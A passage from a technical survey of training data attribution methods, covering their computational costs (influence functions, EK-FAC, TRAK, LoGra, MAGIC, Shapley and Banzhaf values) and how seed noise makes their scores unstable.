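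Grosse and colleagues left out less of their language models. They excluded the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and kept the layers that process each token separately. For models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, attribution can use just those matrices. This covers everything the fine-tuning data changed, but it can't score the data from earlier training.

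We can also reduce n, the number of training examples scored, by screening. Guo and colleagues score only the training examples whose internal representations are closest to the query's, and Grosse and colleagues picked candidate passages by matching keywords. Keeping 10,000 candidates out of a million cuts the number of training gradients by a factor of 100. But screening can miss influential examples that don't resemble the query. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that keyword matching can miss more abstract connections, which matters because in their largest models the influential passages were related to the output by meaning.

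### Avoiding the inverse with LiSSA

The influence formula never uses H⁻¹ on its own. It only needs the product H⁻¹v, where v is the query's gradient. LiSSA, the algorithm that Koh and Liang used, starts with u₀ = v and repeats

$$u_j = v + (I - H_j)\,u_{j-1},$$

where Hⱼ is the Hessian of the loss on a randomly chosen training batch. If u settles down, then on average v = Hu, so u is the product we want. For a single weight with curvature 0.5 and v = 1, the sequence is 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 1/0.5 = 2.

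A computer can multiply a Hessian by a vector in roughly p operations without computing the Hessian itself. Koh and Liang averaged r repetitions of t steps each and found the results accurate when rt was about n. This takes about np operations in total, which is 10¹⁵ for the large model instead of 10²⁷.

LiSSA gives an approximate answer and converges slowly in flat directions. Where the curvature is 0.01, a hundred steps cover only 64% of the distance to the exact answer. Where the curvature is negative, u grows without limit, which is one reason for damping. Each run also solves for only one v, so every new query needs a new run.

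### Factoring the curvature of one layer

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) makes the inverse reusable. For a layer with input x, weight matrix W and output s = Wx, let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to s. Changing the weight Wᵢⱼ changes sᵢ at the rate xⱼ and the loss at the rate gᵢxⱼ, so the gradient of the loss with respect to W is the matrix gxᵀ. Stacking its columns into one vector gives x ⊗ g, where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of x by every entry of g.

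K-FAC replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which needs only first derivatives, and ignores interactions between layers. The curvature of one layer is then

$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[(x \otimes g)(x \otimes g)^\top\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[xx^\top \otimes gg^\top\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[xx^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[gg^\top] = A \otimes S .$$

If V is the query's gradient for this layer, arranged as a matrix, the product with the inverse is

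$$(A \otimes S)^{-1}\,\text{vec}(V) = \text{vec}\big(S^{-1}\, V A^{-1}\big),$$

where vec stacks a matrix's columns. In the large model, G has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries for each layer, while A and S have 16.8 million each. Inverting A and S for all 60 layers takes about 8 × 10¹² operations, and storing them takes 8 gigabytes. The pass over the training data that estimates A and S now takes longer than the inversion, at about 10¹⁵ operations.

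K-FAC assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its output. Suppose a layer has one weight, and its input x and output gradient g are both 2 for half of the examples and both 0 for the rest. The true value of E[x²g²] is 8, but K-FAC approximates it as E[x²]E[g²] = 2 × 2 = 4. It would therefore underestimate the curvature for that weight by half and double the estimated effect of removing an example.

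EK-FAC, the version Grosse and colleagues used, corrects part of this error. It keeps the directions given by A ⊗ S but measures the curvature along each one from the data, so it would give 8 in this example. Deng and colleagues describe it as provably more accurate than K-FAC for the same order of computation. It stores one more number per weight than K-FAC and still ignores interactions between layers.

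### Compressing the gradients

After these savings, most of the remaining work is computing or storing the training gradients, because each query needs a dot product with the gradient of every training example. Recomputing the gradients takes another pass over the training set, or about 10¹⁵ operations for the large model, and storing a million of them at full size would take 4,000 terabytes.

Random projection multiplies each gradient by a random matrix and keeps only k numbers, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. TRAK works with the projected gradients of the log-odds that the model gives to the correct label. If φᵢ is the projected gradient for training example i, φ_q the one for the query, Φ the matrix with a row for each φᵢ, and ŷᵢ the probability that the model gives to example i's correct label, the score from one model is

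$$\tau_i = \varphi_q^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \varphi_i\, (1 - \hat y_i).$$

With k = 4,096, the matrix to invert has only 16.8 million entries and the stored gradients take up 16 gigabytes. Park and colleagues also dropped the leverage factor 1/(1 − h) after finding it had little effect on their estimates. They report that TRAK can match the accuracy of datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times faster, because datamodels may require training tens or hundreds of thousands of models. TRAK still averages over several models, which requires training each one and computing all the gradients again for each.

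The compression adds noise. With k = 4,096, the cosine between two unrelated gradients is typically off by about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Even if none of a million training examples were related to the query, the highest measured cosine would be about 0.08, so projection can hide a real but weak influence. Deng and colleagues mention a further error, which is that multiplying by the curvature matrix can mix the directions the projection keeps with the ones it discards, and the projected calculation leaves this out. Schioppa and colleagues therefore project onto the directions in which the loss curves most. This approximates H well, but it discards the flattest directions, where H⁻¹ is largest.

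Projection can also be slow. Reducing one layer of the large model to 4,096 numbers requires a random matrix with 69 billion entries. LoGra, which Choe and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the same structure as K-FAC. It projects x and g to 64 numbers each, and their product has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. The two projection matrices together have only about 524,000 entries. However, LoGra can represent only 64 directions on each side of the layer. The projected gradients for a million examples over 60 layers also still take up about a terabyte.

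According to *LoRIF*, larger projections give better scores but need more storage and take longer to read from disk. *LoRIF* therefore treats each compressed gradient as a small matrix and stores a low-rank approximation. If a layer's compressed gradient has 4,096 numbers, arranged as a 64-by-64 matrix, a rank-one approximation keeps one column and one row of 64 numbers each, or 128 in all.

Some savings don't change the scores. The dot product of two layer gradients factors exactly:

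$$(x_1 \otimes g_1)^\top (x_2 \otimes g_2) = (x_1^\top x_2)(g_1^\top g_2),$$

which takes about 8,200 multiplications for a layer of the large model instead of 16.8 million. For text, the gradient is a sum over tokens, so the shortcut has to go through every pair of tokens and may not be worth it for long documents. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library, estimates which route takes less computation and uses that one. Its developers report that it runs 3.2 times as fast on average as the fastest existing libraries.

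*Influcoder* (2026) instead trains a small text encoder to imitate the influence rankings of a larger model. The encoder processes examples 18 times as fast as the quickest comparable substitute, but it inherits the errors in the influence scores it learned from and adds its own.

### Scoring groups instead of single examples

Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, divide the n training examples into K groups and score each group as a unit. Leave-one-out then needs K + 1 training runs instead of n + 1. For gradient methods, they compute one gradient of each group's total loss, which takes about as long as the gradient for a single example if the group fits into one batch. If a processor can handle 256 examples at once, the saving stops growing once groups reach that size. Adding up the members' individual scores would save nothing, because it still requires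 every member's gradient.

Reported speed-ups from scoring training examples in groups range from 10 to 50 times. On CIFAR-10, TracIn took 35 seconds to score groups of 1,024 examples, compared with 492 seconds to score examples individually. Grouping saves less when a method spends much of its time on steps that grouping doesn't shorten. In a test of finding wrong labels on the same dataset, groups of 256 cut TracIn's time from 558 to 24 seconds, but LiSSA's only from 835 to 447 seconds, because LiSSA still had to compute the inverse-Hessian product.

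Scoring images in groups loses detail, since one mislabelled X-ray in a group of good ones gets the same score as the rest. The choice of groups therefore matters. When Ley and colleagues grouped images at random, the highest-scoring groups of 64 contained about half helpful and half harmful images. They also tried clustering images by their gradients at a late layer, and all 64 images in the top group then had positive individual scores.

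Grouping sometimes improved the results. A network retrained on CIFAR-10 without the lowest-scoring half of the data reached 90.7% accuracy with group scores and 84.4% with single-example scores. The gap may be due more to weak single-example scores than to the strength of grouping. On HELOC, a two-class dataset of credit applications, removing the lowest-scoring half by single-example TracIn scores left accuracy at 56.3%, not much better than guessing, compared with 72.6% for groups. Grouping can also make scores almost uninformative. For one influence method on a dataset of question-and-sentence pairs, using groups of 256 lowered the measure of how well it found wrong labels from 0.667 to 0.508, close to the chance level of 0.5.

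### Shapley values without retraining

Ghorbani and Zou's sampling methods avoid most of the 2ⁿ subsets of n training examples but still require training many models. Jia and colleagues found these methods practical for simple models and up to about a thousand examples. They instead replace the model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which needs no training. To value a training subset for one validation example, they take the K members of the subset nearest to that example, count those with the same label as the example, and divide by K.

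The exact Shapley values then follow from a short recursion. Sort the training examples from nearest to farthest, and let cᵢ be 1 if the i-th has the validation example's label and 0 otherwise. Start from the farthest example and work inwards:

$$\phi_n = \frac{c_n}{n}, \qquad \phi_i = \phi_{i+1} + \frac{c_i - c_{i+1}}{K} \cdot \frac{\min(K, i)}{i}.$$

Suppose K is 1, the validation X-ray shows a fracture, and the four training X-rays, from nearest to farthest, are labeled fracture, no fracture, fracture and no fracture. The farthest scores 0, the third 0 + 1/3 = 1/3, the second 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the nearest −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. The scores add up to 1, the value of the full set. The second X-ray's score is negative because it lowers the value in one of the six orders of the three nearest, when it is added after the third and before the first.

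Sorting n training examples takes about n log n operations for each validation example, so 10,000 training examples and 1,000 validation examples need about 10⁸ operations once the distances are known. In a test on CIFAR-10, the method ran several orders of magnitude faster than leave-one-out and both of Ghorbani and Zou's methods.

The scores describe the nearest-neighbour classifier, though, not the model to be explained. Substituting one for the other did little harm on the tasks that Jia and colleagues tested. To make distances between images meaningful, they compared the images' internal representations in a network trained on other data. In one test, they used the scores to discard harmful training digits before applying a classifier to digits from a different source. This raised accuracy from 31.7% to 47.0%, compared with 44.9% for sampled Data Shapley, while leave-one-out lowered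 it to 29.4%. Sampled Data Shapley was slightly better at choosing a small subset of a census dataset.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues keep the real model and compute Shapley values inside its single training run. At each step, they ask how much the validation loss would have fallen if the batch had contained only a subset of its examples. For a small step, the reduction is approximately a sum with one term per example,

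$$\frac{\eta_t}{B}\, \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z; \theta_t),$$

where η_t is the learning rate, B the batch size and L_val the loss on the validation set. When a value function is a plain sum like this, each item's Shapley value is just its own term, so there are no subsets to enumerate. An example's final score is its total over all steps. With the exact factoring of dot products, Wang, Mittal and colleagues report that the simplest version adds negligible time to ordinary training.

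This takes far less computation than retraining, but the first-order score is the same gradient dot product that TracIn uses, with a validation gradient in place of the query gradient. Like TracIn, it therefore keeps adding to examples' scores after the weights have stopped changing. The validation set must be fixed before training starts, because changing it requires another training run.

### Why one prediction and a whole dataset cost different amounts

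With retraining, the target function hardly affects the bill, since the same retrained models can answer any number of questions. With gradients it matters a great deal. For m validation queries, the global influence score of a training example is

$$\frac{1}{n} \Big( \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla L(q_j) \Big)^{\!\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z),$$

so an engineer can average the m query gradients first, multiply by the inverse Hessian once, and make one pass over the training set. Explaining 1,000 predictions separately with LiSSA takes 1,000 inverse-Hessian products. If the engineer knows all the queries in advance, a single pass over the training gradients can serve them together, but patients arrive at a hospital one at a time, and each new question would mean another pass.

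Deng and colleagues therefore recommend computing H⁻¹∇L(z) for every training example beforehand and storing it in compressed form. A new query then needs only its own gradient and n short dot products. With LoGra's 245,760 numbers per example, the dot products take about 2.5 × 10¹¹ operations for the large model, some 4,000 times fewer than recomputing the gradients. Storage is worthwhile if there will be many queries, but it saves no computation for a single global score.

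Screening doesn't work for global scores. A radiologist asking about one wrist can ignore training X-rays of other bones, at some risk, but a hospital looking for the worst 1% of its training data has to score all of it. Grouping is therefore more useful for global scores.

Averaging gradients also requires the target to be a mean over queries. Ley and colleagues point out that fairness measures and the F1 score are not such means, so they take the gradient of the dataset-level property directly, which still requires computing only one gradient. Accuracy changes in jumps, so it needs a smooth substitute such as the loss.

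Computing only a training example's average score over the validation set takes less compute, but it loses the scores on individual validation examples, which can be useful. In one experiment, Jia and colleagues tried to find watermarks, which are odd training images that a model's owner plants to prove ownership. The watermarks' mean scores did not separate them well from ordinary images, since both had low scores on some validation images. Each training image's highest score on any validation image worked better, because ordinary images usually help the model on at least one validation image.

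### Exact derivatives through training

MAGIC is the most accurate of these methods for a single query, and the bill for each query is high. It starts at the end of training with the query's gradient, Δ_T = ∇L(q; θ_T), and works backwards. For plain gradient descent, step t adds

$$\frac{\eta_t}{B}\, \Delta_{t+1}^\top \nabla L(z; \theta_t)$$

to the score of every example z in that step's batch, and then updates Δ_t = (I − η_tH_t)Δ_{t+1}, where H_t is the batch's Hessian. In the healing-time model, with a learning rate of 0.5, Δ is 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, going backwards. The slow healer collects −0.9, −0.45, −0.225 and so on, which add up to −1.8, the same value as before. Δ doesn't depend on which training example we are scoring, so one backward pass scores them all.

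The backward pass needs the weights from every step, and saving them all would take far too much storage. Ilyas and Engstrom use an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves some of the weights and recomputes the rest. For T training steps, it computes T + T log T steps and stores about log T copies of the training state. In practice, this takes 3 to 5 times as long as training the model.

The researchers tested MAGIC's scores by deleting a random 1% of the training data and retraining with the same seed. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the average linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, fine-tuned with LoRA, the average was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also correctly predicted the size of the changes caused by deleting data. Its scores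 became less accurate when the researchers deleted more of the data, up to 20%, because a straight-line extrapolation becomes less accurate the further it extends.

MAGIC took 15 minutes on one graphics processor to attribute one CIFAR-10 prediction, and TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But MAGIC's running time grows in proportion to the number of predictions attributed, while theirs stays roughly constant. MAGIC would therefore lose its speed advantage between 20 and 100 predictions.

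A global score needs only one backward pass, however many validation examples it covers. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* explains that a pass can start from any weighted sum of query gradients and returns the same weighted sum of their scores. The paper uses this to estimate many local explanations from fewer passes. If two queries have identical gradients, one pass gives the scores for both. If the gradients of 1,000 queries vary mostly along 50 directions, 50 well-chosen passes may recover most of each query's scores. Each pass also needs a forward calculation to measure how much of each query's scores it has captured.

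The best combinations to measure depend on the purpose. MAGE, one of the paper's two algorithms, minimises the total squared error in the scores, so queries with large scores get priority. SPELL gives every query equal weight, which suits explanations of single predictions. Each algorithm did better than the alternatives on its own objective for a CIFAR-10 classifier and a language model with 92 million weights.

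MAGIC may not work for a long training run from scratch. *MathaMAGICal* applied it to a language model with 86 million weights over 30,518 steps. The backward gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over the run. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3 × 10³⁸, so the gradient overflowed and 44.7% of the scores were not finite. Capping the gradient's size stopped the overflow, but the scores were still poor, with an LDS of 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. Each figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 retrained models, but both are far below 0.96.

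Attribution worked much better over short stretches of training. In a model with 152 million weights, the researchers attributed four windows of 100 steps, and the median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four and at least 0.99 in three. The attribution scores for each window cover only the examples used in its 100 steps. Ilyas and Engstrom's workaround for unstable training has a similar limit. They treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, so the data from those steps get no score.

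In the table below, p is the number of weights, n the number of training examples and K the number of groups. A target is either one query's loss or the mean loss on a validation set.

| Method | Computation | Storage | Question it serves best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 training runs, for any number of targets | One output per model and query | Either, for small models and datasets |
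| Exact Data Shapley | 2ⁿ training runs | One value per subset | Whole dataset, for a handful of examples |
| Exact influence function | np² + p³ operations | p² numbers | Either, for small models |
| LiSSA | About np operations for each target | About p numbers | A few queries, or one dataset-level target |
| EK-FAC | One pass to estimate the curvature, then one pass per target unless gradients are stored | About 3p numbers | Several queries, or one dataset-level target |
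| TRAK | Several trained models and a pass over the data with each | k numbers per example and model | Many queries |
| LoGra | One pass over the data, then short dot products | Thousands of numbers per example and layer | Many queries to a large model |
| Group influence | K batched gradients | One score per group | Whole dataset, where single examples don't matter |
| Nearest-neighbour Shapley | n log n operations per validation example, plus distances | One feature vector per example | Whole dataset, with local scores along the way |
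| In-run Data Shapley | About one training run | One running total per example | Whole dataset, for one trained model |
| MAGIC | 3 to 5 training runs' worth for each target | About log T training states | One query, or one dataset-level target |

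## How scores change from one training run to the next

When the hospital retrains its wrist classifier with a new seed, an attribution method may rank the training X-rays differently. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how much such rankings change. They trained small convolutional networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, or As from Bs, on 800 to 1,000 images. They scored every training image for each of 200 test images, then repeated this with networks that started from different weights or saw the training images in a different order. The table gives the average rank correlation between the scores from two such networks.

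| Method | New initial weights, digits | New initial weights, letters | New data order, digits | New data order, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.037 | 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.005 |
| Influence functions | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.066 | 0.005 |
| TracIn, tracking every step | 0.693 | 0.650 | 0.432 | 0.497 |
| TracIn, using checkpoints | 0.830 | 0.937 | 0.954 | 0.953 |

Leave-one-out effects in one network were almost useless for predicting the effects in another. TracIn's checkpoint version was far more stable, but stable scores aren't necessarily accurate. For example, a method that ranked images by file name would have a correlation of exactly 1 between runs. Some of the most stable methods that K and Søgaard tried were also the worst at finding training examples that an attacker had planted.

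### Where the randomness enters

Randomness can affect an attribution study at three points:

- Retraining. The output of a model retrained without an example depends on the seed as well as the data.
- The model that supplies the gradients. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK compute their scores from a trained model, so a different model gives different scores even if nobody retrains anything to check them.
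- Sampling inside the method. TRAK projects gradients at random, EK-FAC samples labels to estimate the curvature, and Data Shapley samples random orders.

Retraining more models improves the estimate of the true effects but doesn't change the scores. Drawing more projections or orders makes the scores more precise for one model or training procedure, but it can't show what scores another seed would have given.

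A global score also depends on the choice of validation examples. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) recomputed influence scores with different samples of 2,000 evaluation prompts. The gap between the mean scores of two labelled groups ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, so even which group scored higher depended on the sample. Results looked more stable with larger samples, but those samples also shared many prompts.

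The order of the training data can change an example's influence score. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, trained a small network on MNIST digits twice, changing only the order of the first two images of a 1. One of these images had a high influence score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later. K and Søgaard's explanation for TracIn probably applies here. When two examples contain the same information, the one that comes first lowers the loss more, and TracIn attributes the whole reduction to it.

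### Why one example is hard to detect

Suppose the loss on the missed wrist has a standard deviation of 0.3 between seeds, and deleting one training X-ray raises the average loss by 0.01. If we compare R runs with the X-ray to R separate runs without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$0.3 \sqrt{2/R} .$$

To reduce the standard error to 0.005, half the size of the effect, we would need 7,200 runs with the X-ray and 7,200 without it. A single pair of runs would have a standard error of 0.42, which is far too large to detect an effect of 0.01.

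Larger training sets make an example's effect harder to distinguish from the variation between seeds. The influence formula contains the factor 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, so the effect is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the training set, while the variation between seeds may hardly shrink. If that variation stays the same, an effect ten times smaller needs 100 times as many runs for the same relative precision.

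Using the same seed for both runs in a pair can reduce the number of pairs needed. If the losses in each pair have a correlation of 0.99, most of the variation cancels and 72 pairs are enough instead of 7,200. But this only works if training on nearly identical data produces nearly identical models. K and Søgaard kept the initial weights the same when they deleted an image, and their leave-one-out effects still had almost no correlation between seeds. Perhaps each effect was specific to its seed, or small differences grew during training and made the effects close to random.

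Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how deleting each training image affected each test image in two small datasets. One had 150 training images of three kinds of digit, and the other had 500 from CIFAR-10. For each deletion, they trained ten networks with the image and ten without it, and kept the last five checkpoints of each. They then tested whether the mean effect on each test image differed from zero.

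A p-value near zero means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect as large as the one measured. With different initial weights, the average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for CIFAR-10. With the same initial weights but different batches, it was 0.025 for the digits and 0.487 for CIFAR-10. The effect of one training image was therefore often smaller than the noise, even though each image made up a much larger share of the training set than it would in practice.

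The p-values are only a rough guide. The test treats all 2,500 combinations of a checkpoint with the image and a checkpoint without it as independent, which makes the p-values too small. It also doesn't account for the networks sharing starting weights, which can make the p-values too large. Still, Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs with a consistent effect in several experiments. They recommend trusting attribution scores only for such pairs, which are rare.

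### Whether a dataset average is steadier

Averaging over a validation set reduces the noise, but it can reduce the effect of deleting a training X-ray even more. Suppose the noise is independent across 1,000 validation wrists, so averaging divides it by √1000, or about 32. If the deletion raises the loss equally on every wrist, averaging leaves the effect unchanged and makes it about 32 times easier to detect. If the deletion affects only one wrist, averaging divides the effect by 1,000 and makes it about 32 times harder to detect.

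The noise isn't fully independent across the 1,000 predictions either, because each training run produces all of them. If a run produces a generally worse model, its predictions are worse for many wrists at once, and a larger validation set doesn't remove that variation.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separates the two parts for the error rate. Let err be a model's true error rate on an unlimited supply of X-rays, err_S its error rate on a validation set S of m X-rays, and err_x its error on a single X-ray, which is 0 or 1. All the variances are over training runs. Then, averaged over possible validation sets,

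$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\text{Var}(\text{err}_S)\big] = \text{Var}(\text{err}) + \frac{1}{m} \Big( \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}(\text{err}_x)\big] - \text{Var}(\text{err}) \Big).$$

The last term is never negative, so runs differ more in validation accuracy than in true accuracy. If the average variance on a single X-ray is 0.05 and m is 1,000, validation accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points even if every run had the same true accuracy. If 10,000 training examples together raise accuracy by 40 points, each contributes 0.004 points on average, and this noise is about 180 times that amount.

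Wang and Jia computed the value of 20 CIFAR-10 images, 5 of them mislabelled, for validation accuracy in five runs that differed only in the training seed. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for Data Shapley, so these rankings were unstable even though they were based on accuracy over a whole dataset. The correlation was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, which gives every subset of the training data equal weight.

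They also counted how many images stayed near the top or stayed near the bottom of the ranking in all five runs. For leave-one-out and Data Shapley, under 10% of images did, even when "near the top" meant the top half. Random rankings would give about 6% with that cutoff.

### Why Banzhaf rankings change less

Suppose we train once on each subset of the training data and measure the validation accuracy, V, and that each measurement has independent noise with standard deviation s. With 20 training examples, there are about a million subsets.

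Leave-one-out uses only two of these measurements, so the noise in its score has a standard deviation of 1.41s. The Shapley value uses all of them, but it gives every subset size the same total weight. The empty subset and the subset of all the other examples are the only ones of their size, so each gets far more weight than a typical subset of ten. The noise in a Shapley value has a standard deviation of about 0.10s, and 94% of its variance comes from four measurements: V of the empty set, of the example alone, of all the other examples, and of the full set. The Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.002s.

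Less noise doesn't help if the differences between examples' scores shrink as well, and Banzhaf values can be very small, as they are for ten copies of one X-ray. Wang and Jia therefore compare the noise with these differences. They consider two examples, one of which raises V by at least τ more than the other, on average, at every subset size. The safety margin is the smallest total error in V that could reverse the order of their scores. With 20 examples, the margin is 13 times as large for the Shapley value as for leave-one-out, and 512 times as large for the Banzhaf value. Wang and Jia prove that no method satisfying the symmetry, dummy and additivity axioms has a larger margin than the Banzhaf value.

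The Banzhaf value's margin grows in proportion to 2^(n/2). If every subset's V is equally noisy, the total error grows at the same rate, because the number of subsets doubles with each new example. So the Banzhaf value can tolerate about the same amount of noise per subset however large the dataset is, while the other two methods can tolerate less as the dataset grows.

There are too many subsets to train on all of them, so both values have to be estimated, and the Banzhaf estimates are also less noisy. A Banzhaf value is the average V of subsets with the example minus the average V of those without it, so every trained model helps to score every example. With M models, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2s/√M. When the Shapley value is estimated from random orders, each of the n examples gets only M/n measured gains, so the noise is about s√(2n/M). For 2,000 examples, the Shapley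 noise is about 32 times as large as the Banzhaf noise.

The guarantee covers the worst possible errors in V, not the errors that seeds usually cause, and it applies only when one example is better than another at every subset size. Rare examples may not meet that condition, since they can be worthless in a small training set and useful in a large one. Data Banzhaf's results on flipped labels also showed that a steadier ranking isn't always better.

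### Noise in the linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) correlates a method's predictions with the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data. Those outputs also vary with the random seed, which lowers the correlation even for a method that perfectly predicts each subset's average output across seeds. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) calculated the size of this reduction in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*.

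Write the output for one query after training on subset S as F(S) + ε, where F(S) is the average over seeds and ε is the noise from one seed. Let λ be the variance of ε divided by the variance of F(S) between subsets. If someone trains R models on each subset and averages their outputs, the noise variance falls to λ/R times the variance of F(S), so

$$\text{measured correlation} = \frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}} .$$

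The formula applies to the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but the LDS uses rank correlation. Vary and colleagues convert between the two by assuming that predictions and outputs are jointly normal, which was a close approximation in their tests. They estimated λ for an image classifier, BERT on QNLI (a dataset of question-and-sentence pairs), and GPT-2 on WikiText-2 (a collection of Wikipedia text). The last three columns of the table show the results of applying the formula to their medians over queries.

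| Model and data | Median λ | Share of the true correlation left with 1 seed | With 5 seeds | With 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 47.5% | 77.0% | 92.4% |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 91.7% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 84.8% | 96.3% | 99.0% |

The image classifiers started from random weights, while the language models started from the same pretrained weights every time. This probably explains much of the difference in λ.

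Five seeds per subset is a common choice, so published scores on CIFAR-10 may be about a quarter too low, while those on QNLI are nearly right. The same factor applies to every method tested on a given query, so the noise should rarely change which method scores highest, but it makes comparisons between datasets misleading. The noise explains only a small part of why scores on CIFAR-10 are low. If these figures apply to TRAK, its LDS of about 0.36 would rise to roughly 0.47, which is still far from 1.

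A λ of 3.43 describes subsets that leave out half of the training set. The noise is far larger relative to the effect of deleting a single example. Suppose the effects of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images add up and are all the same size, half positive and half negative. The variance of F(S) is then 12,500 times the square of one image's effect, and the noise has a standard deviation about 207 times that effect. Measuring the effect to within half its size would take about 343,000 independent runs with the image and as many without it. Real effects vary in size, so some images would be much easier to detect, but the noise still makes tests that remove many examples at once more practical.

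Averaging over more seeds reduces the noise, but with a fixed number of training runs it leaves fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues instead train as few as two models per subset and estimate the noise from the difference between their outputs. Suppose the two-seed averages have a variance of 2.7 between subsets, and the two outputs for the same subset have an average variance of 3.4. Averaging two seeds halves the noise variance to 1.7, so the variance of F(S) is 2.7 − 1.7 = 1. A measured correlation of 0.30 is then corrected to 0.30 × √(2.7 / 1), or 0.49. On CIFAR-10, this correction with two seeds removed more of the bias than averaging over 20 seeds. The method needed two to five times fewer retrained models to estimate the usual five-seed LDS.

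The number of subsets matters too, because a rank correlation computed from a small sample is too close to zero on average. With ten subsets and normally distributed data, estimates of a true rank correlation of 0.5 would average about 0.46. Vary and colleagues apply a known correction for this. On CIFAR-10, estimates from 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as estimates from 96 without it.

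### Averaging scores over several runs

K and Søgaard's remedy for unstable scores is to average them over many models. If an example's score is a stable part plus independent noise, averaging over E runs divides the variance of the noise by E. When scores from single runs have a correlation of r with each other, scores averaged over E runs have a correlation of

$$\frac{E\,r}{1 + (E-1)\,r} .$$

By this formula, averaging about 150 runs would raise Data Shapley's correlation in Wang and Jia's experiment from 0.038 to the Banzhaf value's 0.856. Leave-one-out would need nearly 6,000 runs. These are rough estimates from 20 images, but they show that averaging is practical only when single runs already agree to some extent.

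Gradient methods need fewer models. Vary and colleagues find that an ensemble's LDS rises with E according to a formula like the one for retraining seeds, with λ replaced by c, the noise-to-signal ratio of the scores. If c is 4, a single model gives 45% of the LDS of an unlimited ensemble, and ten models give 85%. Researchers can estimate c from two models to decide whether a larger ensemble is worth the computation. Forecasts from two models were within 0.008 of the measured LDS, although TRAK needed five on CIFAR-10 because its scores were noisier.

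In K and Søgaard's experiments, averaging scores across training runs helped every method find planted examples in at least one of the two datasets, but only TracIn worked well on both. Some of the failures may therefore come from errors in the methods themselves, which every run shares and averaging can't remove.

K and Søgaard argue that leave-one-out should no longer be the standard for judging other methods because its effects are unstable. That seems too strong, because the average leave-one-out effect over seeds is still well defined, even if a single pair of runs estimates it poorly. But the average describes the training procedure rather than any one trained model, and two training examples with the same average effect can have very different effects in individual runs.

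### Comparing whole distributions of outcomes

Panda and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle. Deleting example d₁ always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Deleting d₂ raises it by 1 point with probability 0.1 and otherwise does nothing, so both deletions raise accuracy by 0.1 points on average. An engineer who will retrain only once and wants a sure gain should delete d₁, but one who will train 22 models and keep the best should delete d₂, because there is a 90% chance that at least one of them gains the full point.

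Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose that attribution should predict how the whole distribution of outcomes changes when someone removes an example. Let P be the distribution of a measurement, such as the loss on one query, over runs that include the example, and Q the distribution over runs that leave it out. Their distributional influence is any chosen measure of the difference between P and Q. One choice is the difference in means, which is the usual averaged effect. Another is the change in variance. A third is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes in P would have to move to match Q. For two normal distributions with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it is

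$$W_2 = \sqrt{(m_1 - m_2)^2 + (s_1 - s_2)^2} .$$

Suppose the loss on a wrist X-ray has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across training runs. Deleting training X-ray A raises the mean to 1.3 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, while deleting B raises the mean to only 1.1 but the standard deviation to 0.7. A ranks first by the difference in means (0.3 against 0.1), but B ranks first by the Wasserstein distance (0.51 against 0.3).

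Deleting a training point can change how much predictions vary between runs without changing their average much. Mlodozeniec and colleagues fitted networks to points along a line and found that deleting the point x₃₀ changed the average prediction at a test input most. Deleting x₃₁ changed the average only modestly, but it made predictions vary so much between runs that x₃₁ had the largest Wasserstein influence. They also found MNIST images whose deletion changed the variance of a measurement but hardly changed its mean, and retraining confirmed these predicted effects.

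One way to predict Q, the distribution of outcomes without the example, is to train several models on all the data and use unrolled differentiation to estimate how each would change if the example were removed. This avoids retraining without the example but still takes several training runs. Comparing the two sets of outcomes by Wasserstein distance doesn't show whether the example is helpful or harmful, because the distance has no sign. The distance is also usually above zero even for two small samples from the same distribution.

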